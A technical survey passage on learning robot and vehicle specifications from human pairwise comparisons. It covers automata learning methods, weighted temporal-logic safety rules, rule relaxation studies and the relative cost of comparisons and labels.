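An exact check requires a teacher who has the correct machine in a form that a program can compare with the proposed one. Hsiung and colleagues therefore also tested sampled checks, Angluin's substitute, which uses random sequences. They ran each task 100 times with sampled checks and varied the number of sequences per check, for example from 25 to 500 in six of the CraftWorld tasks. As the number of sequences grew, the share of runs that learned the correct machine approached 100% in all 14 tasks.

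They also trained agents on the learned machines and measured regret, the reward an agent loses by training on the learned machine instead of the true one. Regret fell towards zero as the samples grew.

The researchers tested each learned machine on a separate set of sequences, ranging from about 35,000 for the simpler tasks to 24.6 million for the largest. The set included sequences built from paths through the true machine, which could expose mistakes that random sequences would miss. This was sensible because the random sequences averaged five events and only about 1.4% had twenty or more, so a check based on random samples has little chance of finding a mistake that appears only late in a long task.

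### How far REMAP avoids labels

REMAP never queries the label of a sequence it chooses, but each counterexample includes the sequence's true output. That output is a label for a yes/no rule and a number for a reward machine. Comparisons were meant to replace numerical answers of this kind.

In the recharging example, the true value of rpr added no information, because comparisons had already shown that rpr was equal to the empty sequence and the solver had deduced that the value was 0. True values matter more when there are many possible outputs. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and the table contains two unknowns with different values, the lower and higher values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 10, or 1 and 10. Comparisons can't distinguish these cases. They also can't determine the output if every sequence so far has the same value.

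If a rule's only outputs are 0 and 1, the answer "r is better than p" means that r is acceptable and p is not. That one answer labels both sequences. This lets REMAP rule out "accept everything" and "reject everything", which Shah and colleagues' comparisons cannot do.

This requires a stronger assumption about the user. Membership-respecting preferences can rank two acceptable trajectories in any way, but REMAP requires the user to answer "equal" for every such pair. If a user reports preferring a short lawful route to a long lawful one, REMAP will classify the long route as unacceptable. To avoid this, the user has to ignore speed, comfort and everything else that doesn't affect acceptability, and it would then be just as easy to label each route acceptable or unacceptable.

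Hsiung and colleagues suggest that comparisons could also come from records of behaviour. For example, a program could rank the ways drivers avoid debris on a road by how often each appears in dashcam footage. People then wouldn't have to answer questions, but the most common manoeuvre isn't necessarily acceptable.

Sampled equivalence checks need the most labels. Hsiung and colleagues use Angluin's formula to set the number of sequences in each check. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the first check needs 369 sequences and the second 439. The two checks in the recharging example could therefore take 808 sequences, whereas L∗ needed 14 labels to fill its whole table. A ten-state machine with two outputs may need 11 checks, or about 7,900 sequences.

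The simulated teacher has access to the true output of every sequence, so it can easily check thousands of them, but a person would have to label each one. REMAP thus replaces only the labels in the table, which are fewer than those needed for checking.

Comparisons could in principle replace some of these labels too. Hsiung and colleagues define a weaker test, which a proposal passes if it ranks every pair of sequences the same way as the teacher. A person could apply this test to random pairs. If a yes/no rule accepts some sequences and rejects others, passing the test on every pair would show that the proposal is correct, because the ranking then determines which sequences are acceptable. But Hsiung and colleagues used exact outputs in their proofs and experiments, so the number of comparisons this would take remains unknown.

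### Preferences with incomparable outcomes

REMAP does not need the answer "cannot compare", since any two outputs have an order. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, allow outcomes that have no order between them. In their main example, a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids in a garden. Its battery is limited, and rain or a bird can interrupt its work, so it may not be able to achieve the best outcome.

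| Outcome | Example | Place in the user's order |
|---|---|---|
| tulips first, then at least one other type | tulip, daisy | best |
| two types, starting with daisies or orchids | daisy, tulip | middle |
| only tulips | tulip | middle |
| no flowers, or only daisies, or only orchids | daisy | worst |

The user can't compare the two middle outcomes. A reward function couldn't express this, because it gives each outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The order of events matters, as it does in the drying rule, so "tulip, daisy" is better than "daisy, tulip".

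Rahmani and Fu represent such preferences with a preference automaton. It works like a finite automaton, but each state has a rank instead of being accepting or rejecting. The ranks are partially ordered, so some pairs may have no order between them. To compare two sequences, a program runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of the final states. If the ranks are the same, the sequences are equally good. If one rank is above the other, that sequence is better. Otherwise, the sequences are incomparable.

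Here, a "cannot compare" answer rules out every automaton that ranks the two sequences equally or puts one above the other, whereas in Shah and colleagues' elimination loop it removes no candidates.

A preference automaton doesn't mark which outcomes are acceptable, but it limits which sets of outcomes could be. If the user's preferences are membership-respecting, the bee robot's four outcomes allow only six specifications. A specification can accept no outcomes, only the best one, the best one with either or both of the middle two, or all four. If the user labels outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, three labels are always enough to identify the right specification. Rahmani and Fu don't look for one, because they want a robot to plan for the best outcome it can reach.

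### Finding the smallest preference automaton

Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether a preference automaton with at most k states fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete. A program can easily check a proposed automaton by running each pair of sequences through it, but deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as any other problem whose proposed answers are easy to check.

The hardness proof turns labelled sequences into comparisons. Every two acceptable sequences are ranked equal, every two unacceptable sequences are ranked equal, and every acceptable sequence is ranked above every unacceptable one. Ten acceptable and ten unacceptable sequences, for example, give 190 comparisons. A preference automaton with k states fits these comparisons exactly when an ordinary automaton with k states fits the labels. A fast method for the comparison problem would therefore also solve the label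 problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

Rahmani and Fu extend a 1992 method that merges states one pair at a time instead of searching for the smallest automaton. Their program first groups sequences that the comparisons show to be equal, directly or through a chain of other sequences, and each group becomes a rank. The program then builds a prefix tree and tries, in order, to merge each node with an earlier one. It rejects any merge that would force two nodes with different ranks into the same state.

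They demonstrate this with sequences made up of two events, x and y. The user prefers sequences where the numbers of x's and y's are both even or both odd to sequences where one is even and the other odd, but can't compare the both-even sequences with the both-odd ones. The program first tries to merge the node for x with the root of the tree. After this merge, x would leave the automaton in its starting state, so x and xx would need the same rank. The user prefers xx, so the program rejects the merge. It eventually merges 15 nodes into four states, which record whether the number of each event is odd or even. The whole process took 0.074 seconds.

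The program keeps the first merge that doesn't conflict with the comparisons and never reconsiders it. This makes it fast, but the automaton can be wrong if the comparisons that would have exposed a bad merge are missing.

### When the comparisons are sufficient

Rahmani and Fu call a set of comparisons a characteristic sample if it satisfies four conditions:

- The sequences cover every transition of the true automaton, starting from the shortest route to each state.
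- When one of these shortest routes and a one-event extension of any of them lead to different states, the sample includes a continuation that gives the two sequences different ranks.
- At least one of the compared sequences ends in each state.
- The comparisons, together with what follows from them, give the correct relation between every two sequences in the sample.

With a characteristic sample, the program is guaranteed to find the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the sample. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, which concerns arbitrary sets of comparisons.

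To see how often random comparisons meet the conditions, Rahmani and Fu used the true automaton for the bee robot to generate samples of 50 to 700 sequences. They compared each sequence with a third of the others in one experiment and with half in another. The table shows, for each sample size, how many of the ten samples were characteristic and how many let the program find the correct automaton.

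| Sequences | One third: characteristic | One third: correct | Half: characteristic | Half: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The program sometimes succeeded without a characteristic sample, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the first experiment, samples with 300 or more sequences failed only the fourth condition. They contained the right sequences but not enough comparisons between them.

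A person could not answer anywhere near this many comparisons. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes about 10,000 comparisons. Most of them are redundant, because the bee robot has only four ranks. A program that chose its own questions could compare each new sequence with one example of each rank found so far, which would take fewer than 800 comparisons. Rahmani and Fu's program can't do this, because it works on a fixed set of comparisons and has to start again whenever someone adds one. They leave the choice of questions to future work.

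A user also could not tell when to stop, because checking whether a sample is characteristic requires the true automaton, which the user is trying to find. Rahmani and Fu's program has no equivalence check that could detect a wrong result.

### Rewards that add up

In REMAP, the value of a sequence is the output of the state where it ends. But a robot's reward is usually a total over many steps, and people may compare trajectories by their totals. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends the method to such cases with a program called QUINTIC. The value of a sequence can be the sum of the outputs along the way, a discounted sum, their product, or, as in REMAP, the final output alone. Which of these applies must be specified in advance.

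With totals, comparisons may not show whether two steps have the same reward. Suppose trajectory A has a higher total than trajectory B both before and after their last steps:

| | A before | A after | B before | B after | Larger last reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | A (3 against 2) |
| Case 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | B (3 against 2) |

Every comparison among these four totals gives the same answer in both cases, so the program can't determine which of the last steps earned more. It can't test whether its table is closed and consistent without determining which entries are equal.

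QUINTIC therefore guesses that as many unknowns are equal as the constraints allow, which favours machines with few states. If the guess produces a machine the teacher rejects, QUINTIC tries other values, then goes back and makes a different guess. It limits how many guesses can build on one another and raises the limit only when every chain within it has failed. Without this limit, the program never finished on some targets when values were products.

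QUINTIC learned all 25 machines in Hsiung and colleagues' tests, again with a simulated teacher. It needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP on average, and its solver took longer on all but trivial targets. Some of the extra comparisons came from wrong guesses, which made the table larger than necessary.

In some tests, the teacher reported only that the proposed value for a counterexample was wrong, without giving the true value. Providing true values didn't reliably reduce the number of guesses, although it tended to shorten the solver's running time. A teacher may therefore not need to give the value of each counterexample, but still has to find the counterexamples.

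## Learning preferences within fixed safety rules

Some drivers would rather roll slowly past a stop sign than stop, which is illegal. A specification learned from their comparisons may allow this. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by having an expert write the traffic rule first. The comparisons are then used only to learn which lawful trajectories a passenger likes best.

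### The satisfaction margin

Karagulle and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as speed and distance change over time. Let d be the distance left before the stop line and v the car's speed. Without a clause against reversing, their stop-sign rule is

◇□(d ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0)

Here ◇ means "at some point", □ means "at every step from then on" and ∧ means "and". The car must stop before the line and stay there until the recording ends.

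The logic also gives each trajectory a satisfaction margin, a signed number for how well the trajectory meets the formula. A program computes it from the inside out:

| Part of the formula | Its margin |
|---|---|
| a condition f ≥ 0 | the value of f |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A | the smallest margin of A at any step |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A at any step |
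| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. If the margin is 0, the trajectory may satisfy or violate the formula.

The stop-sign rule is an example of this last case. The condition v = 0 combines v ≥ 0 with −v ≥ 0, so its margin is 0 when the car is at rest and negative otherwise. No trajectory can have a positive margin, and every car that stops lawfully gets the same score. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a signal that is plus infinity when the car is at rest and minus infinity when it is moving. A car that stops 2 metres before the line then has a margin of 2. One that stops 1 metre past the line has a margin of −1, and one that never stops has a margin of minus infinity.

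The margin works like a reward function with a cutoff at 0. The expert fixes the cutoff by writing the formula, so the program doesn't need labels to find it.

### Positive weights

The plain margin is always larger for the car that stops farther from the line, which may not be what a passenger wants. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) lets a designer assign positive weights to each side of an "and" or an "or" in a formula, and to each time step of an "always" or an "eventually". The weights express priorities, for example when a robot can't complete all of its tasks. Few users could choose the weights themselves, so Karagulle and colleagues learn them from comparisons.

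Suppose car A stops after six seconds, 2 metres before the line, and car B stops after four seconds, 1 metre before it. If every weight is 1, A ranks higher because its margin is 2 and B's is 1. If the weight of "at some point" is 3 for the fourth second and 1 for all others, A's margin is still 2 but B's rises to 3. B now ranks higher, which matches the preference of a passenger who likes to stop early.

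Karagulle and colleagues give an example with two measured quantities, s₁ and s₂, over four time steps. The formula is ◇(−s₁ ≥ 0 ∧ s₂ ≥ 0), which requires s₁ to be at most 0 and s₂ to be at least 0 at the same time step at least once. The condition on s₁ has weight 1, and the condition on s₂ has weight 2.

| Step | s₁ | s₂ | Smaller of −s₁ and s₂ | Smaller of −s₁ and 2s₂ | Weight of step | Weighted result |
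|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

"Eventually" takes the largest value over the four steps. The plain margin is 2, from step 4, and the weighted margin is 6, from step 3.

The weights could change the size of the margin but not its sign. Multiplying a number by a positive weight keeps its sign, and the sign of the smaller or larger of two numbers depends only on the signs of those numbers. Each trajectory's weighted margin therefore has the same sign as its plain margin. A violating trajectory can never outrank a satisfying one, so the learned ranking is always membership-respecting.

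The program searches for weights that give the preferred trajectory the larger margin in as many pairs as possible. Doubling all the outermost weights doubles every margin and leaves the ranking unchanged, so weights between 0 and 1 are enough. If a person prefers a trajectory that violates the safety rules to one that satisfies them, no weights can match that answer, and the program fits as many of the other answers as possible.

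### The driving study

Eight people compared simulated trajectories in two scenarios, the stop sign and a pedestrian crossing the road. In the pedestrian scenario, the car had to stay behind the crosswalk and below a speed limit until the pedestrian had gone. For each scenario, Karagulle and colleagues generated 100 trajectories that obeyed the rule and formed 50 pairs that were different enough for people to tell apart. They randomly split each person's answers into 35 pairs for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times.

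The program tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. A second version adjusted the weights step by step, which requires smooth approximations of "smaller" and "larger". If these are too smooth, they can break the guarantee about signs. The baselines were a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. Both used the plain margin and five features that summarised how quickly the car's motion varied.

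| Method | Stop sign: training | Stop sign: test | Pedestrian: training | Pedestrian: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, stepwise search | 80.2% | 72.4% | too slow | too slow |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

With random search, the weighted formula predicted people's choices about as well as the baselines at the stop sign and slightly better at the crossing. Eight people are too few to establish a difference of three percentage points, but the fixed rule does not seem to have made the predictions worse. Some of the errors came from inconsistent answers. People answered the stop-sign questions twice, and every method did worse on those who changed their answers more often.

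Karagulle and colleagues then tested whether each method would rank a lawful trajectory above an unlawful one. They used one participant's answers and simulated 100 trajectories that broke the stop-sign rule.

| Training pairs | Weighted formula | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs of lawful trajectories | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| the same, plus 50 pairs of a lawful and an unlawful trajectory | 100% | 87% | 100% |

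When trained without examples that violated the safety rules, both baselines did worse than chance. The plain margin was one of their features, but nothing in the training data showed that its sign mattered. Adding violating examples fixed most of the problem, though a perfect score on 50 test pairs doesn't guarantee the same on other pairs. Realistic violations are also hard to collect, because staging them on a real road is dangerous.

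The weighted formula's 100% score follows from the mathematics, so the test could only reveal weaknesses in the baselines. The test also put the baselines at a disadvantage, because a designer who has the rule could discard every trajectory that violates it before applying a Bradley–Terry model, and that combination would also score 100%. The weighted formula still has a practical advantage, because existing control software can use it directly to generate new trajectories.

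### Fewer questions and extra rules

Karagulle and colleagues found that comparing even 50 pairs could overwhelm people. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues used the weighted margin as the reward in a Bradley–Terry model and chose each comparison by information gain. With simulated answers, the program needed a median of 10 comparisons in each of two scenarios, compared with 25.5 and 24 when comparisons were chosen at random.

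Eleven people then sat in a driving simulator and answered at most 12 comparisons for each of two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and overtaking. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful trajectories for each scenario. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used to learn them and 79% of the answers to three further comparisons. Each of these compared the top-ranked trajectory with the lowest-ranked one, the middle one or one chosen at random. At least the comparison with the lowest-ranked trajectory should have been easy, so 79% is a modest result. It rose to 86% when the researchers counted only the cases in which the program's calculated confidence in its weights was at least 99%.

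The formula for the pedestrian crossing included limits on acceleration and on sudden changes in acceleration. Any reasonable driver would meet both limits, but the researchers added them to give the program more weights to adjust.

The weights are hard to interpret. When two parts of an "and" have equal margins, the part with the smaller weight determines the result if the margins are positive, and the part with the larger weight determines it if they are negative. A large weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the passenger cares a lot about that part.

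### Finding the best weights

Random search can miss the weights that fit the most answers. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists.

The obstacle is that weights in a formula do multiply each other. In the example above, the 6 at step 3 is the step's weight times the condition's weight times s₂, or 3 × 2 × 1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

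log 6 = log 3 + log 2 + log 1

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the ranking stays the same.

Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the program first prunes the formula separately for each trajectory. For a satisfying trajectory, it removes every part with a zero or negative margin. In the example, it removes step 1, which has a negative margin and can't supply the largest value under any weights because the other steps have positive margins. For a violating trajectory, it keeps only the parts with negative margins and compares their sizes. The researchers prove that pruning and taking logarithms leave the best weights unchanged.

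The first test used a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions within ten seconds and reach a third within the next ten, without entering a forbidden square. The method learned from three sets of made-up answers to the same five comparisons. The second set reversed one answer from the first, and the third reversed all five. Each set led to a different route, so the method responds to preferences, but a single mistaken answer could also change what the robot does.

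### Ranking Formula 1 cars

The researchers also used finishing orders from the Italian Grand Prix at Monza in place of human preferences. They trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested on the 2025 race. The formula had five parts: laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. The limits were loose, such as a lap time of at most 150 seconds, so the ranking depended mainly on the margins and their weights. A second formula left out lap times.

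Accuracy is the share of car pairs ranked in the right order. The figures for random search are averages over 1,000 runs. The solver had four hours for each problem.

| Formula and cars | Training: random search | Training: solver | 2025 race: random search | 2025 race: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts, finishers only | 86.7% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Five parts, all cars | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
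| No lap times, finishers only | 86.7% | 93.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| No lap times, all cars | 81.3% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 64.7% |

The solver always fitted the training races better than random search, but it predicted the 2025 race better in only one of four cases. The worst result came from the formula without lap times when the data included cars that failed to start or finish. Its accuracy fell from 90.2% in training to 64.7% in the 2025 race. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the weights had captured chance features of the earlier races. They suggest a stronger penalty on large weights or a more representative formula. With only one test race, the exact figures mean little, but a better fit to past answers evidently does not guarantee better predictions of new ones.

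### Which rankings a formula can produce

These studies assumed that some set of weights would match a person's preferences. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, examine this assumption. One of their examples is the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", where x and y could be a car's clearance on its left and right. The weighted margin is the smaller of w₁x and w₂y. They apply it to four trajectories:

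| Trajectory | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Four trajectories have 24 possible rankings. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the order here, and trying every ratio produces just six of them. (The paper lists seven, but two of those can't occur and one that can is missing. The ranking 3, 2, 1, 4, for example, would need w₂ to be both smaller and larger than w₁.)

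The formula "(x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" accepts the same trajectories as "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", but it has six weights instead of two and can produce all 24 rankings. Joining the two copies with "and" also gives six weights but adds no new rankings. Two experts could therefore write rules that permit the same behaviour, but only one of the rules could match a given user's preferences.

Some other preferences can't be learned because no choice of weights can express them. Under the stop-sign rule above, for example, a car that stops 2 metres before the line always outranks one that stops at the same moment 1 metre before it, so the program can't learn that a passenger likes to stop close to the line. To make that preference learnable, an expert would have to add a condition whose margin grows as the car gets closer, such as "stop within 10 metres of the line".

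Karagulle and colleagues provide a test for whether a formula can rank a given set of trajectories in every order. When they applied it to the robot's navigation rule with twelve trajectories, the test couldn't confirm that every order was possible, probably because many of the trajectories were nearly identical. A failed test doesn't rule out any ranking. They also showed that the same rule can rank some set of 45 trajectories in every order, but the robot may not be physically able to follow those trajectories.

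The safety guarantee also rules out some rankings by design. Satisfying trajectories must always rank above violating ones, so with three satisfying and two violating trajectories, a formula can produce at most 3! × 2! = 12 of the 120 possible rankings.

### Letting users relax their own rules

In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) use comparisons to find out which rules a person is willing to relax. Thirty-one people drew traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of a simulated factory. They could add roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and drew an average of 21 rules each. At first, the robot treated every rule as binding.

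Each comparison showed the robot's current route beside an alternative, with how long each took and which rules it broke. The program gave every rule a hidden weight, measured in time. Suppose the current route takes 90 seconds and the alternative takes 60 but crosses an area the person wanted the robot to avoid. Avoiding the area is worth at most 30 seconds to the person if they choose the alternative, and at least 30 if they reject it.

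Within 20 comparisons, 30 of the 31 people accepted at least one alternative. They chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons and rejected the original route at some point in 62% of the delivery tasks they saw. The robot's trips took an average of 1.81 times as long under the original rules as with no rules. After the comparisons, they took 1.55 times as long, even though the program kept each rule as strict as the answers allowed. The robot also became less predictable, which may matter to people working near it.

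People who drew more rules tended to accept more alternatives, and Wilde and colleagues conclude that they had not foreseen the drawbacks of their rules. Almost half of the participants wanted to edit their rules during the comparisons. Some were frustrated at having to choose between two bad routes. Others rejected a route that broke one minor rule and one major rule, although they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. The program couldn't tell which rule had led them to reject the route.

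None of these people could have relaxed a rule with the weighted formulas, because a route that breaks a rule always has a negative margin. This strictness is right for a stop sign, but not for a no-go area that someone drew without knowing it would add 30 seconds to every trip. Wilde and colleagues therefore apply their method only to non-mandatory rules, and their robot avoids obstacles whatever the user prefers. A designer could combine the two methods by fixing the legal requirements and letting comparisons adjust the other rules, but someone would still have to decide which rules to fix.

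### The price of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the rules in the formula, so it does not ensure safety if a rule is missing. If an expert forgets the drying rule for the tiled floor, a trajectory in which the robot recharges while wet gets a positive margin. A user who cares mostly about speed may then teach the program to rank that trajectory first.

A rule can also be too strict, as the clearance rule in Chang and colleagues' pedestrian scenario may have been. Most people in that scenario preferred holding course. If the rule were part of a fixed formula, holding course would have a negative margin, and no number of comparisons could raise it above a lawful swerve. The program could at least report that no weights fit these answers, which would alert the expert to a possible mistake. But in both driving studies with weighted formulas, people compared only lawful trajectories,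 so they had no opportunity to object to a rule.

Writing the formula takes expertise even when the rule is familiar. For example, the obvious way to write "stop at the stop sign" gives every lawful trajectory the same margin of 0, and someone has to notice this and know how to fix it. The Formula 1 study expresses the hope that language models will translate ordinary descriptions into formulas, which would help with the notation but not with requirements that people forget to include.

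## What comparisons cost compared with labels

Shah and colleagues chose the cost ratio in their experiments and did not measure how hard people find either kind of question. A person's actual effort depends on how many answers the program needs, how long each one takes, and how often an answer is wrong.

### Seven small languages

The program used about 2.03 extra comparisons for each label it saved on the floor task, and about 2.4 on the car's limits. Shah and colleagues also tested it on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small automata that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. Each language is a rule about sequences of zeros and ones.

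The simulated teacher again ranked every acceptable sequence above every unacceptable one, but this time the researchers designed the rest of the order by hand. Some of the automata have a sink, a rejecting state they can never leave, like "failed" in the drying rule. Of two unacceptable sequences, the teacher preferred the one that took longer to reach the sink or, if neither reached one, the one with the longer acceptable opening. For two acceptable sequences, the teacher tried all four ways of adding two more events and preferred the sequence that stayed acceptable more often.

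Language 4, for example, is the earlier rule that allows no more than two zeros in a row. The sequence "1" stays acceptable after any two further events, but "100" stays acceptable only if the next event is a one, so the teacher preferred "1". A person might well prefer a robot that breaks a rule late to one that breaks it early, but few people would choose between two sequences by counting their acceptable continuations.

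The table shows the results at a cost ratio of 8, using the usual definitions of the languages. "Mixed" means the program could request both labels and comparisons.

| Language | Acceptable sequences | Labels only: labels | Mixed: labels | Mixed: comparisons | Labels only: total cost | Mixed: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only ones | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
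| 3 | no odd run of zeros after an odd run of ones | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | no more than two zeros in a row | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | an even number of zeros and of ones | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | numbers of zeros and ones differ by a multiple of three | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | zeros, then ones, then zeros, then ones | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

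Shah and colleagues report the average numbers of labels and comparisons over 20 runs, but not the total costs. The totals come from putting those averages into their cost formula, with a cost of 8 per label and 1 per comparison. They exclude equivalence checks, which also supply labels but were equally frequent with both methods.

Comparisons reduced the number of labels for every language. They cut the total cost for language 5 by more than half, but raised it for languages 4 and 7. Given the spread between runs, the increase for language 4 could be partly due to chance, but the increase for language 7 is too large for that.

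Dividing the number of comparisons by the number of labels saved gives the label-to-comparison cost ratio at which the two methods break even. For language 5 this is 9.1 / 7.2, or about 1.3, so comparisons are worthwhile even if a label takes only slightly more effort than a comparison. The ratio is 8.6 for language 4 and 12.1 for language 7. By the same calculation, labels are the better choice at the other settings. At a cost ratio of 1, the mixed method has a higher total cost than labels alone for all seven languages. Its total cost is lower for two languages at a ratio of 2 and for four at a ratio of 4.

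Part of the extra cost comes from how the program chooses questions, not from comparisons themselves. Suppose a label costs 8 times as much as a comparison, but the designer sets the ratio to 1. For language 4, the program then requests 12.5 labels and 10.5 comparisons, at a true cost of 110.5. This is less than the 138.7 with the correct setting and the 132.8 for labels alone. With the correct setting, the program requests too many comparisons because its loss formula favours them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions could be improved. But for language 7, no setting they tried costs less than labels alone at that ratio.

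### Proofs about linear rules

These counts describe one program. Mathematicians can say more about what any program would need to learn a linear classifier, such as the car's rule that accepts a trip if a weighted sum of promptness and clearance exceeds a cutoff.

With two features, each item is a point on a plane and the classifier is a line dividing it. If the items lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from all the others. The labels of all the other items may therefore not determine the last one, so in the worst case a program needs every label.

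Kane and colleagues show how comparisons can add information to labels. Suppose the car's owner accepts a trip with a 10-minute wait and 2.4 metres of space, but prefers one with a 6-minute wait and 2 metres. The owner has gained by giving up 0.4 metres to save four minutes. Under a linear rule, making the same exchange again must be another improvement, so a trip with a 2-minute wait and 1.6 metres of space is also acceptable. Labelling the first two trips acceptable would not be enough to show this, because the line between acceptable and unacceptable trips could fall between the second trip and the third.

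Their program for two features works in rounds:

1. It picks 30 items at random and asks for a label on each.
2. With up to 30 comparisons, it finds the acceptable item and the unacceptable item closest to the dividing line.
3. It extends the reasoning above from these two items to label as many of the remaining items as it can without asking.

Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining items, so the expected number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of items. This is exponentially fewer questions than labels alone require, but the advantage appears only in large collections. For 1,000 items, the expected total is at most about 1,200 questions (20 rounds of 60), which is more than the 1,000 needed to label every item. For a million items, it is at most about 2,400.

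With three or more features, the saving can disappear. Kane and colleagues prove that some sets of n items need a number of questions proportional to n, even when the program can ask for both labels and comparisons. Their lower bounds use items that many different classifiers put in the same order by distance from the boundary. Comparisons can't distinguish these classifiers, so the program has to use labels.

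Comparisons again reduce the number of questions under either of two conditions. The first is that each item has a short description, for instance because the features are yes/no properties. With 20 such features there are 1,048,576 possible items, and a program that uses only labels may need the label of every one. A program that also uses comparisons needs on the order of 20², or 400, questions, before constants and logarithmic factors. Kane and colleagues leave open whether a computer could choose those questions quickly enough. The second condition is a gap between the acceptable and unacceptable items, provided the number of features stays small. This limit on features matters because Kane and colleagues also construct n items with a wide gap and n + 1 features that still require a number of questions proportional to n.

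They trace all these results to the inference dimension, the smallest k such that in any set of k items, the label of at least one can be determined from answers about the others. For two features it is 5. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/ε if the inference dimension is finite, and at least in proportion to 1/ε if it is infinite, where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate.

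All of this assumes that every answer is correct. Xu and colleagues allow mistakes in both labels and comparisons. Their program sorts a sample of items with comparisons, cuts the ranking into groups, and searches for the group where acceptable items begin. At each step it collects several labels from one group and takes a majority vote. The number of labels no longer depends on the number of features, because the comparisons have reduced the problem to a search along one ranking.

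If a small share of the labels is wrong in the most damaging way possible, the best methods that use only labels need a number of labels proportional to the number of features, d. With comparisons, the total number of questions is also proportional to d, so the program replaces labels with comparisons without asking fewer questions overall.

The outcome is better if labels merely become less reliable close to the boundary. Let N be the number of labels needed to find a cutoff on a single line under that noise. Labels alone take on the order of N × d answers, while labels and comparisons together take on the order of N + d. With N = 10 and d = 20, that is 200 answers versus 30, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Xu and colleagues also give lower bounds for any method that uses both kinds of answer, and conclude that their totals are close to the best possible.

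The guarantee requires very accurate comparisons. For the classifier to reach an error rate of ε, at most about ε² of the comparisons can rank an unacceptable item above an acceptable one. That is about one comparison in a hundred for a 10% error rate, and one in ten thousand for a 1% error rate.

### Comparing and scoring

The practical argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than labels. Shah and colleagues write that humans are "relatively bad at answering membership queries" and cite three studies. Phelps and colleagues (2015) compared pairwise comparisons with a Likert scale, a graded scale such as 1 to 5, for judging medical images. Burton and colleagues (2021) proposed an alternative to Likert scales for child development research, in which people pick the best and worst items from a set. Palan and colleagues (2019) combined demonstrations with comparisons to teach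 robots reward functions.

None of these is a test of yes/no labels on robot behaviour. The first two are about grading, which is a different task because a person using a five-point scale has to keep four boundaries steady from one item to the next, rather than the single boundary that yes/no labels need. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) say more cautiously that comparisons are popular because researchers assume they are easier than absolute scores.

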